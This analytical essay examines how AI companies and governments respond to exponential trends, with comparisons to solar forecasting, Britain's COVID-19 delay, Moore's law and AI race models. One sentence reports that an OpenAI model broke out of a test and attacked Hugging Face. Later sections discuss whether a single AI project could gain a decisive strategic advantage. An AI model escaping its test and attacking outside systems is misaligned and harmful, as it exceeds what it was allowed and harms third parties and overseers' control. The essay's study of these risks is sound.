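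Apple is a better example of inattention. *Apple's AI rollout has not gone very smoothly* (Tom's Guide) reports that before ChatGPT, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, was reluctant to spend what better AI would require without a clear end goal. He and Apple's head of AI, John Giannandrea, then spent weeks testing ChatGPT. Apple's top software executives decided in early 2023 to rebuild its voice assistant Siri, according to West Hawaii Today (2024). In October 2023, a Bloomberg column quoted by MacDailyNews (2023) said Apple's executives had been "caught off guard" and people inside the company considered this a big miss, though chief executive Tim Cook said Apple had been working on the technology for years.

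Like the American local officials, Google and Apple were reacting to a popular product more than to a leap in AI's abilities. Both companies had enough money and customers to catch up after a late start, but a government that responds late to a dangerous model may not be able to make up for the delay.

### Why a believer might buy too little

Someone can be confident about the trend and still not act fully on it. Amodei explained the reason when Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if it expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a few years.

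Anthropic's revenue had grown about ten-fold a year by Amodei's rounded figures, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. Another two years at that rate would take it to $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Data centers take a year or two to build, so a company has to order enough computing power for that level of sales long before it knows whether the sales will come. Amodei imagined committing to $1 trillion of computing a year for five years, or $5 trillion in all. The table compares that yearly bill with revenue if growth turns out differently.

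| Revenue growth from the start of 2026 | Yearly rate at the end of 2026 | Yearly rate at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against the $1 trillion bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold a year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | None |
| Five-fold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Ten-fold a year, but starting a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Five-fold growth would be extraordinary for any company, but it would still bankrupt this one. Amodei said that even $800 billion of revenue wouldn't be enough to save it. If the company buys too little computing power, it survives, but it turns customers away and has less computing power for research.

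Suppose a chief executive thinks ten-fold growth is 80% likely and five-fold growth 20% likely. Ordering $1 trillion of computing a year carries a 20% chance of ruin. Ordering $250 billion means missing a lot of sales if growth is ten-fold, but the company survives either way. A cautious executive would probably order something close to $250 billion. An outsider who inferred the forecast from that order would conclude that the company expected five-fold growth, even though its leader thought ten-fold growth was four times as likely.

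Amodei was also less certain about sales than about technology. He gave even odds that the country of geniuses would arrive within one to two years, or perhaps three, and 90% odds that it would arrive within ten. He thought revenue in the trillions might take another year or two after that, and could conceivably take five. His company could therefore go bankrupt waiting for customers to adopt AI, even if he was right about its abilities.

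Patel wasn't fully convinced. He said he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing power to run a real country of geniuses, and that Amodei's caution seemed compatible with expecting trillions in value only ten years from now. Amodei replied that the industry as a whole was, he estimated, building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and tripling this each year, which would bring it to around 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. By this estimate, the industry was building roughly as much as his forecast implied, even though no single company could safely risk everything on that forecast.

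His caution may have hurt Anthropic. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, describes a memo in which OpenAI told investors that "Compute is the ballgame", and argues that Anthropic will probably suffer for underestimating demand. OpenAI had an obvious reason to tell investors this. But if Kim is right, Anthropic prepared for too little growth even though its leader is one of the strongest believers in exponential growth.

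Governments have much less excuse for holding back, because a ministry that hired testers and drafted emergency rules would not go bankrupt if progress then slowed.

### What the spending reveals

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spend the most on AI data centers. In autumn 2025 they expected their capital spending for the year to exceed $380 billion, according to Reporter.gr's *Κύμα δαπανών χωρίς προηγούμενο*, which cites CNBC. They spent $410 billion. By February 2026 their plans for the new year totalled more than $630 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. By the end of April the total had risen to $725 billion, 77% more than they spent in 2025, according to Financial Times figures in Banker's *Технологичните компании ще похарчат 725 млрд. долара за изкуствен интелект* (2026). In July Amazon raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, and Alphabet raised its plan from $190 billion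 to as much as $205 billion (NDTV Profit, *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*).

If capital spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would reach about $4 trillion in 2029. This is close to Amodei's estimate for the industry, although his figure was for the yearly cost of computing power. The companies have not promised to spend that much in 2029, and some data center companies have indicated they may slow down if necessary.

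The repeated increases suggest that executives underestimated how much they would want to spend, even a few months ahead. But higher spending doesn't always buy more computing power. Part of Meta's increase in April came from rising component prices, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. Companies may also spend more because they fear falling behind rivals, whatever they think of the trend.

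These budgets don't show that the companies expect AGI. Google's cloud business had sales of $20 billion in one quarter and more than $460 billion of contracted work still to deliver, so Alphabet could justify a lot of building with existing orders. Meta has no cloud business, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts in April that it had no "very precise plan" for how to develop each of its AI products. The four companies also have large profits from other businesses and could survive a mistake that would destroy Anthropic, so they may be spending more than Anthropic even though they are less convinced that AGI is coming.

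Investors also limit what leaders can do. Meta's shares fell by more than 6% after it raised its spending plans in April, and by nearly 8% after its results in July. The budgets are decent evidence that these leaders don't expect demand for AI to collapse soon, but very weak evidence about whether they expect AI to match the best human experts in two years or in twenty.

### Whether leaders watched the risks as closely

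OpenAI's leaders worried about dangerous AI from the start. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and wanted more work on safety. But their plans for computing power were much more concrete. In July 2017 Sutskever listed four things OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI": the best results each year, more chips, more staff and an overwhelming hardware advantage. He gave numbers for the chips and the staff, and none of the four items was about safety.

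The companies later began to set safety thresholds in advance. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards for any model that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. Twenty months later, in May 2025, Anthropic applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI published a similar policy in December 2023 and first treated a product as highly capable in biology 19 months later, in July 2025.

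In both cases the company wrote its rule before it needed one and had safeguards ready when it decided the rule applied. This resembles Grace's suggestion for governments, and it seems to have worked reasonably well. But such a rule can leave little time. A government that had begun an 18-month response on the day either policy came out would have finished one or two months before the company acted.

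Warnings inside a company can come very late. In mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team told Amodei they were concerned that, without the right safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help people create bioweapons. Anthropic had been testing for this danger for well over a year, but according to Bloomberg Businessweek, the model was only days from release when the warning came. Anthropic decided that the model fell short of the threshold and released it that month.

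The dates also mark when companies made a decision, which may be after a model became dangerous. Companies judge their own models and lose money if they hold one back. They have more room for interpretation when a threshold is vague, as in METR's disagreement with Anthropic over automated research.

Many employees wanted more than company policies. On 28 July 2026, a group of them published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI that helps build better AI could speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the resulting systems. More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By early August it had 1,324 signatories, including Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

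The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. It explains that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signers wanted to shorten the response time before anyone agreed that a response was necessary.

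Their concern was older than the letter. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey, cited by Fortune in September 2026, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. But the letter appeared only a week after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes the attack as the moment the worry stopped being abstract. AI researchers understood the trend better than almost anyone, but they too may have needed a focusing event before they acted.

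Their employers reacted differently. OpenAI backed the letter and said it hoped to help develop the tools. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said he had discussed the need to slow down. Meta's chief scientist signed on the same day that Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Two days later, Amazon announced its extra $20 billion of capital spending, with most of its budget going to AI.

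## How officials handled other fast-growing trends: solar power, COVID-19 and computer chips

AI's record is still short, but three other trends have lasted long enough to show how people responded to them. Energy analysts underestimated solar power for more than a decade. British ministers were slow to act on COVID-19 in early 2020, although they had seen worst-case estimates. Chipmakers followed an exponential trend closely for decades, partly because their own work sustained it.

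### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. Its central scenario roughly shows what would happen if governments carried out their announced policies. For years, this scenario projected that annual solar additions would stay about the same or fall, while actual additions kept growing. pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* gives critics' comparisons for the 2010 and 2015 editions, and the magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) covers the 2018 edition. The 2019 figures come from Evans (2019), *‘Profound shifts’ underway in energy system, says IEA World Energy Outlook*, and Down To Earth's *IEA projects rapid increase in installed solar capacity by 2040*.

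| Edition | Central scenario, in gigawatts (GW) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 GW in total by 2024 | The total reached 180 GW in January 2015 |
| 2015 | Yearly additions stay below their 2013 level until at least 2035 | Analysts already expected a record 55–60 GW that year |
| 2018 | Yearly additions fall to 90 GW by 2035 | The world added at least 605 GW in 2025 |
| 2019 | Under 140 GW a year until 2040, for a total of 3,142 GW | The total passed 3,000 GW in early 2026 |

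Counts of the solar capacity added worldwide in 2025 vary. The IEA's first figure was 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The *Fact Sheet* (2026) from IEA PVPS, a research programme linked to the agency, gives 698 GW. Even the lowest count is more than four times the additions projected for any year before 2040 in the 2019 scenario.

If the world adds the same number of gigawatts every year, total capacity rises in a straight line. So the IEA was doing much the same as the reader in the first example who redraws a straight line after each new measurement. The energy researcher Koomey points out in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the agency raised its starting point every year to match the latest data but then kept the projection almost flat.

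Koomey thinks the agency treated government policy as the main, perhaps only, reason people install solar panels. On that assumption, demand stays the same if policies do. But panels have historically become 20–25% cheaper each time cumulative production doubled. Suppose the world has 500 GW of solar panels and adds 100 GW a year for twenty years. The total reaches 2,500 GW, which is 2.3 doublings, so panels end up 40–49% cheaper. At that price, people would very likely want to buy more of them, even if policies hadn't changed.

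This can't be the whole explanation, because the 2019 edition expected the cost of solar electricity to halve by 2030 and still projected low additions. Evans suggests that the agency also assumed too high a cost of capital, at 7–8% a year for every kind of power plant. If investors will accept less, this assumption makes plants that are expensive to build but cheap to run look worse than they are. Evans also points to the agency's expectation that solar power would lose value as it spread, because panels all produce most of their electricity around midday.

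The IEA's defence is that its projections are not predictions. Its *World Energy Outlook 2019* (2019) states that it "does not provide a forecast of what will happen". When a journalist asked about the low solar numbers in November 2015, the agency's head, Fatih Birol, said they reflected government support at the time of the projection and would rise if support did. An IEA analyst later said that China's policy changes had sped up global growth, and that outside China, renewables as a whole were below the 2009 edition's projection.

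This is a reasonable defence of any single edition, since a projection that assumes fixed policies isn't wrong just because policies change. It is less convincing for the whole series. Evans found that the agency had raised its solar outlook in every edition up to 2019, and anyone who sees support for a technology grow year after year should expect some further growth. Birol also said that the agency's climate scenario, which assumed strong support, had the solar numbers "on the dot". But Lopez and colleagues, in a 2025 analysis that Pielke discusses in *Hits and Misses*, found that solar additions far exceeded even the agency's scenarios that assumed governments would meet their climate goals.

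The agency also makes real forecasts, and these were too low as well. IEA's *Global solar PV market set for spectacular growth over next 5 years* (2019) predicted 1,200 GW of new renewable capacity by 2024, 60% of it solar (about 720 GW). Figures from IEA PVPS imply a total solar capacity of about 2,300 GW at the end of 2024, up from 495 GW when the agency made its projections, so actual growth was more than twice the forecast. Some of that growth came from policies that governments adopted during the 2022 energy crisis, which the agency could hardly have foreseen.

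Commercial forecasters made similar mistakes. In 2019, BloombergNEF (BNEF), a research company, expected yearly solar additions to pass 300 GW by 2040, but they were about twice that by 2025. For 2022, the IEA forecast 162 GW and BNEF's conservative forecast was 163 GW, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. The world added about 240 GW that year, judging by growth rates in RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* (2026).

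Growth in yearly solar additions then slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, and stopped in 2026, at least for now. In early 2025, BNEF expected 753 GW of additions in 2026. It cut that forecast to 649 GW in December 2025 (pv magazine, *BNEF flags potential global solar slowdown in 2026 as China cools*, 2025) and to 584 GW by October 2026 (pv magazine, *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026*, 2026). By late November, the forecast was 556 GW. The IEA expected 547 GW in 2026, which would be the first fall in more than a decade, and only 632 GW in 2030, about the same as in 2025 (Øvrebø, *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, 2026).

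The main cause was a policy change in China, which installed over 60% of the world's new solar capacity in 2025. Producers there must now sell their electricity on the open market, at much lower prices. BNEF also says that several large markets are nearing saturation and that operators must switch panels off for more hours to protect the grid. The IEA had therefore been right that solar power would lose value as it spread, but it expected this to slow the market at under 140 GW a year, and the slowdown came at more than 600 GW. BNEF's early forecast for 2026 was 35% above its latest one, so an official who had learned to raise every solar forecast would have been even further off.

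### COVID-19 in Britain

The World Health Organization declared an international emergency over the new coronavirus on 30 January 2020. On 16 March, the British government asked people to keep their distance from each other, and on 23 March, 53 days after the declaration, it imposed a lockdown. A public inquiry concluded in November 2025 that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000 (RTHK's *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025)).

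If locking down a week earlier would have prevented 48% of the deaths, the delay multiplied them by 1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9, slightly less than one doubling. At the three-day doubling time of American cases that month, a week contains 2.3 doublings, and locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 80% of the deaths. One likely reason the British figure is lower is that people there had already begun to stay at home after 16 March, which slowed the spread before the lockdown. The 48% also comes from a model and covers deaths only up to 1 July, so it doesn't show how many of the people saved would have caught the virus in a later wave.

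Hallett called February "a lost month". The Cabinet didn't meet during the school half-term break, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson didn't chair any meetings of the government's emergency committee that month, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Kucharski recommends counting growth in doublings. If infections doubled every three days, they would double almost ten times in February, making an outbreak about 800 times larger. This shows how much can change while a government waits a month, but it isn't an estimate of lives lost, because Britain had few infections that early and travellers brought in many more later.

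Delay also made the eventual response harsher. BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports the inquiry's view that Britain might have avoided a lockdown if voluntary measures had begun before 16 March. A government that starts late in an epidemic may therefore need much more drastic measures, which the earlier calculations of slack did not account for.

It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from failing to see the growth and how much from hesitating after seeing it. *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* (Ireland, 2025) quotes the inquiry's conclusion that governments "failed to appreciate the scale of the threat". But KION, a Californian broadcaster, quotes Hallett as saying that all four UK governments knew up to 80% of people could be infected in a reasonable worst case. Ministers may have known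 this figure without taking it seriously, like people who predict AI's growth rate but reject what it implies.

Ministers seem to have failed to grasp the danger in February, but their delay in the week before the lockdown looks more like hesitation. By 16 March, they knew enough to ask the whole country to change its behavior, and they had seen Italy lock down its entire population a week earlier, but they still tried voluntary measures before compulsory ones.

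Kucharski wonders how much better the debate would have been if policymakers had routinely written down what they expected and compared it with what happened. Written predictions would also help an inquiry separate the two kinds of failure, by showing whether a minister who waited had missed the growth and predicted only a few thousand cases by April, or had predicted half a million and waited for some other reason.

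### Computer chips

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. In 1975 he found that it had, but he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years, according to Computer History Museum's *1965*. Moore's law is known for its accuracy partly because of this revision, which was large. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the number of components by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by only 32.

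By the early 1990s the pace was getting harder to keep up. A new generation of chips needs better printing equipment, purer materials and new ways of testing, which come from different companies. A supplier that invests heavily in new equipment will lose money if the others aren't ready to use it. The American industry responded with the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) describes how hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government agreed on what the industry would need over the next 15 years, with a separate roadmap for each major technology. The effort became international in 1998.

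Doubling every two years for 15 years gives a 180-fold increase. Nobody knew how to make such chips when the planning began, but the roadmap set out what each supplier would have to achieve and by when. It created the kind of common knowledge that Yudkowsky says a fire alarm creates, since every company knew the schedule and knew the others were working to it.

Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, traces how Moore's law became a self-fulfilling prediction, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* argues that nothing about it was inevitable. The industry executive Wally Rhines disagrees and thinks Moore's law is one case of a general learning curve, according to Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. The inflation-adjusted cost of an electronic switch had been falling by a fixed percentage since the days of vacuum tubes, so faith in Moore's law can't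 have started the trend.

Both explanations could be right. On a learning curve, costs fall as companies produce more. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, that cut could take one year or ten, depending on how fast production doubles. Companies that expect the trend to continue build more factories, which moves them along the curve faster. Solar panels became cheaper in this way even while the IEA's main scenario showed almost no growth in the market, so the trend could continue without officials expecting it, as long as manufacturers and buyers did.

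### How far the cases resemble AI

| | Solar power | COVID-19 in Britain | Computer chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measured the trend | Agencies and market analysts | Government scientists | The companies making the chips and their suppliers |
| Who paid for mistakes | Mostly investors and the public | The public | The same companies |
| How fast feedback came | Yearly | Within weeks | With each generation of chips |
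| Whether belief helped the trend | Yes, by encouraging investment | No, it made people more careful | Yes, through shared plans |

The risk of quickly losing money seems to explain only part of why chipmakers followed exponential growth better than solar forecasters did. A chipmaker that planned for half the usual progress would have had nothing competitive to sell within a few years, whereas the IEA could publish low solar projections for a decade and remain influential. But BNEF also underestimated solar power, even though its customers pay for accurate forecasts. Chipmakers had a further advantage because they could help make their forecast come true.

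Like chipmakers, AI companies plan years of spending around a predicted trend, in their case from scaling laws, and the spending helps keep the trend going. However, the chip roadmaps covered only things the industry wanted, such as smaller components. A company that misjudges how soon its models will be good at hacking may lose some business, but hospitals and banks would bear much of the damage. An equivalent roadmap for governments would list the safeguards that must be ready before AI can do 8-hour hacking tasks, with a date for each.

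Of the three trends, solar power most closely matches how officials receive forecasts of AI. The IEA warned that its scenarios weren't forecasts, and AISI gave a similar warning about its own report, but people who needed a forecast had little else from either body to use. The comparison fails on the consequences, because although underestimating solar power may have led to bad investments in coal and gas plants, no single year's mistake was irreversible, and governments could buy cheap panels even if they hadn't expected them.

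COVID-19 is a better example of what happens when the public suffers for a late decision, though ministers had advantages they may not have with AI. They knew what a pandemic was, could count deaths, and could order people to stay at home within days of deciding to, whereas the main AI laws have taken 22 months or more.

AI's slower growth partly offsets these delays, but less than it seems to. If cases doubled every three days, the 53 days between the declaration of a global emergency and Britain's lockdown would have been almost 18 doublings. A law that takes 22 months spans fewer than five doublings at AISI's rate of one every 4.7 months. But an epidemic doubles about 20 times between its first case and its millionth, while AI needed only 4.9 doublings to get from 16-minute hacking tasks to 8-hour ones. A government could therefore respond to AI within far fewer doublings than Britain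 took and still use up nearly all its warning time.

### Exponentials that stopped

People remember these cases because the growth was spectacular. They rarely discuss the many things that grew quickly for a few years and then stopped, so a list of famous cases of exponential growth makes early alarm seem justified more often than it is. A fair test would take every trend that was growing fast in, say, 1990 and count how many were still growing fast ten or twenty years later.

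Forecasts of solar power's growth have differed widely. An appendix to *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) extended solar energy's growth of 42.5% a year, a doubling about every two years, which would give it 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2025 solar power supplied just over 8% of electricity. Electricity was only about a fifth of the energy people used in 2019, so solar's share of all energy was probably around 2%. The appendix was only meant to show what would happen if past growth continued, and the IEA has defended its flat projections in much the same way.

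*One hundred percent renewable energy generation in 2030* (2021) calculated that unconstrained growth of wind, solar and hydropower would cover all electricity by 2025 and all energy by 2030. It warned that growth could be much slower if countries didn't remove the obstacles. The IEA now expects renewables to generate half of the world's electricity by 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026).

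The IEA has also overestimated growth. Between 2006 and 2008, when coal use was rising quickly, it projected a massive increase in coal power, but had cut that projection substantially by 2010. Pielke complains that climate scientists kept using a scenario with a similar coal boom for many years afterwards. He has long campaigned against that scenario, but the delay he describes is real, and it suggests that people can be as slow to notice the end of a trend as its beginning.

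The clock speed of processors, the number of steps they take per second, doubled about every two years from 1990 until 2004, when it stalled at just under 4 gigahertz. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors ran at only about 6 gigahertz, because faster chips get too hot. The number of components on a chip kept growing throughout. Someone who tracked clock speed would have concluded that progress in computing was over, but might not have noticed any change if they had tracked components instead.

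False alarms about epidemics can do harm too. In 1976 an outbreak of swine flu at an American army base reminded health officials of the 1918 pandemic, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The virus never spread beyond the base, and the government stopped the programme within three months, after some of those vaccinated developed a rare form of paralysis. The officials had acted early against a threat that could have grown exponentially, as Hallett's inquiry wished British ministers had done in 2020. They might have done better to make the vaccine but store it unless the virus appeared elsewhere.

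## How attention to the trend affects races between developers

A government that notices AI's growth early may want to speed it up, because advanced AI is valuable as well as dangerous and a rival might get it first. This differs from an epidemic, which health officials want to slow down. Faster AI development could use up the warning time gained by noticing the trend early.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

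*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

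A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Giving up all precautions adds one point to a team's score, while at µ = 2 capability alone gives the best possible team a two-point lead over the worst.

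Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team would do better by changing only its own safety level. They compare the risk of disaster when teams know different amounts about each other. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, with e = 1 and µ = 2.

If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each thinks it has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/2, but it also raises the chance of a disaster by ε in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain is never larger than the loss, so both teams choose complete safety and no disaster happens.

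If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. Weaker teams take more risk because they would otherwise probably lose. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster.

If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger one knows that its rival is only 0.3 behind. It has to reduce its safety level to 0.3, because at any higher level the rival could win by taking almost no precautions. The chance of disaster is now 70%. If the weaker team's capability were 0.5 instead of 1.2, the stronger team could choose complete safety, since its rival could at best tie. So knowing rivals' capabilities makes a close race more dangerous and a lopsided one safer.

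The table gives the average risk of disaster over all possible capabilities, using the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

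Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information. But they acknowledge that when enmity is low and capability counts for little, as in the third row, teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only their own capability. The last row matters at least as much for anyone trying to draw attention to AI. If news of AI progress persuades three more teams to enter a two-team race, the risk when every team knows everything rises from 42% to 67%.

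These results depend on strong assumptions. Teams in the model can't make agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams might. Capability is fixed, whereas real companies and governments that notice AI spend more on it. Everyone also knows exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners. A team that didn't believe in the danger would take no precautions, since they would seem to slow it down for no benefit. So in this model, learning about the danger makes teams more careful, even though learning about rivals can make them less careful.

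### When luck can decide the winner

The team with the higher score always wins in that model, however narrow its lead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. The leading state wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead)), where lead is its margin in points and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. With a lead of 0.3, a state wins 57% of the time if m = 1 and 95% of the time if m = 10.

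As decisiveness falls, cutting corners on safety helps less, so both states take more care. Their care increases fastest when they know each other's capabilities, because two equally capable states can both see that a small sacrifice of safety no longer settles the race. A state that knows only its own capability, and knows it is weak, still has reason to gamble. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore find that public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In the case they plot, the switch happens at about m = 6. They agree with Armstrong and colleagues that complete ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge, but companies that test their own models every week can hardly remain completely ignorant.

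Another version of the model covers races in which the loser can also cause a disaster. If both states' precautions count equally and enmity is 1, each state's safety level can fall by half, because each state bears the whole loss of speed from its own precautions but gets only half the benefit. AI looks more like this version than the original, since the incidents of summer 2026 involved three rival companies, and they can't all have been in the lead.

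Nobody knows the true value of m for AI, so governments have to act on their beliefs about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states expecting rapid progress probably also believe that small leads are decisive. If so, an official who finally understands AI's doubling time might cut corners even without learning anything new about rivals. Whether that would be a mistake depends on how much power a lead of a few months brings.

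### Whether a lead of months is enough

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if progress is smooth. He put the chance of this at 30% or more, assuming for the sake of argument that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He was disagreeing with people who expect smooth progress, who often assume that no single developer could take over the world because others would always be close behind.

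He started from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have beaten the whole world of 30 years earlier. If change is 10 times as fast, a three-year lead should matter as much as a 30-year lead did then. If it is 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months should be enough.

As in Grace's scenario, a project could build up such a lead without inventing more than the rest of the world, by using everyone else's published discoveries and keeping its own secret. Secrets leak, but Kokotajlo saw no reason for spies to become 10 or 100 times as fast just because research had. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to make a bomb. Britain failed to keep its industrial technology secret, but he thought a whole economy was much leakier than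 one AI project.

Kokotajlo later decided that a central part of this argument was wrong. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind also pushes both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks. Published research acts like the wind because it speeds up the leader and its rivals alike.

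Suppose a developer is 100 ideas ahead of a rival that gains 100 ideas a year, which gives it a one-year lead. Research then becomes ten times as fast. The leader now gains 1,000 ideas a year, of which 900 are public and 100 are secret. A year later, its lead has doubled to 200 secret ideas, but the rival can gain that many from public research alone in under three months, so the leader is ahead by much less time than before.

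Three months at the new pace bring as much progress as a little over two years at the old one. Measured in years of progress at the old pace, the developer's lead has grown from the one year it began with, but it is far short of the ten years it would have been if the developer had stayed twelve months ahead. Kokotajlo compares keeping a three-year lead throughout a smooth takeoff to stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

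Kokotajlo still partly holds this conclusion. He thinks a short lead can be decisive when progress is fast, and that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. A commenter pointed out that spying and leaking are partly social, so they might not speed up along with the technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would help enough.

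### What a developer gains by noticing first

A developer that notices the trend first and buys chips a year early gets a year's head start, but loses much of it when rivals notice the trend too and everyone speeds up. OpenAI's leaders bet on computing power in 2017, and in 2020 OpenAI published the formula that gave other developers a reason to do the same. Even a jump may not give a developer a lasting lead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview on AISI's longest hacking tasks by the time AISI published its results.

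A lead lasts longer if only the leader speeds up. At the 1.9-fold speedup that METR found, every ten months Anthropic would gain nine months of progress on a rival still moving at the old pace. If the rival then found the same methods, it could cover those nine months of progress in under five months. The size of the lead therefore depends on how long the leader can keep its methods to itself.

A company that believes in the trend early has a reason to be secretive. In Kokotajlo's original scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" and use their best discoveries only internally. Governments would then find it harder to see the trend, so officials could notice it later because one company noticed it early. But a company can't easily hide its orders for data centers.

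Some developers might prefer to use a lead for safety work. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that is far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win. But a company that saves a six-month lead for safety work at the end may find that its rivals can by then catch up in three months. It would need to do more of that work early, before its lead shrinks.

### Szilard and the chain reaction

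The physicist Leo Szilard noticed the possibility of nuclear weapons before almost anyone else. In 1933, more than five years before anyone discovered that uranium atoms could split, he realized that an element that released two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. He patented the idea and in 1936 assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

When physicists learned in early 1939 that uranium could split, Szilard asked colleagues in New York and Paris not to publish their measurements of the neutrons it released. The Paris group, led by Frédéric Joliot-Curie, refused and published in March and April. Within days of the April paper, German physicists were writing to their government about the uses of uranium. Although Szilard had tried hardest to keep the idea quiet, he then helped start the race because he thought Germany might win it. That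 August, Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted with Szilard, which warned of new bombs and asked for faster American research.

At first, most physicists did not take the race to build an atomic bomb seriously. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries kept publishing. American scientists began to hide their results around 1940, when success looked more likely. Once the estimates had narrowed, the United States increased its spending until the Manhattan Project took up 0.4% of the country's GDP in 1944. Work continued even though Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues' calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but some of them worried until after the first test. Continuing the work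 despite this worry fits the prediction that people cut more corners as a race becomes more decisive.

The secrecy probably slowed Germany down, but it also revealed the project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that the physicists who used to write them were working on a weapon, and he wrote to Stalin. AI companies that suddenly stopped publishing could alert their rivals in the same way.

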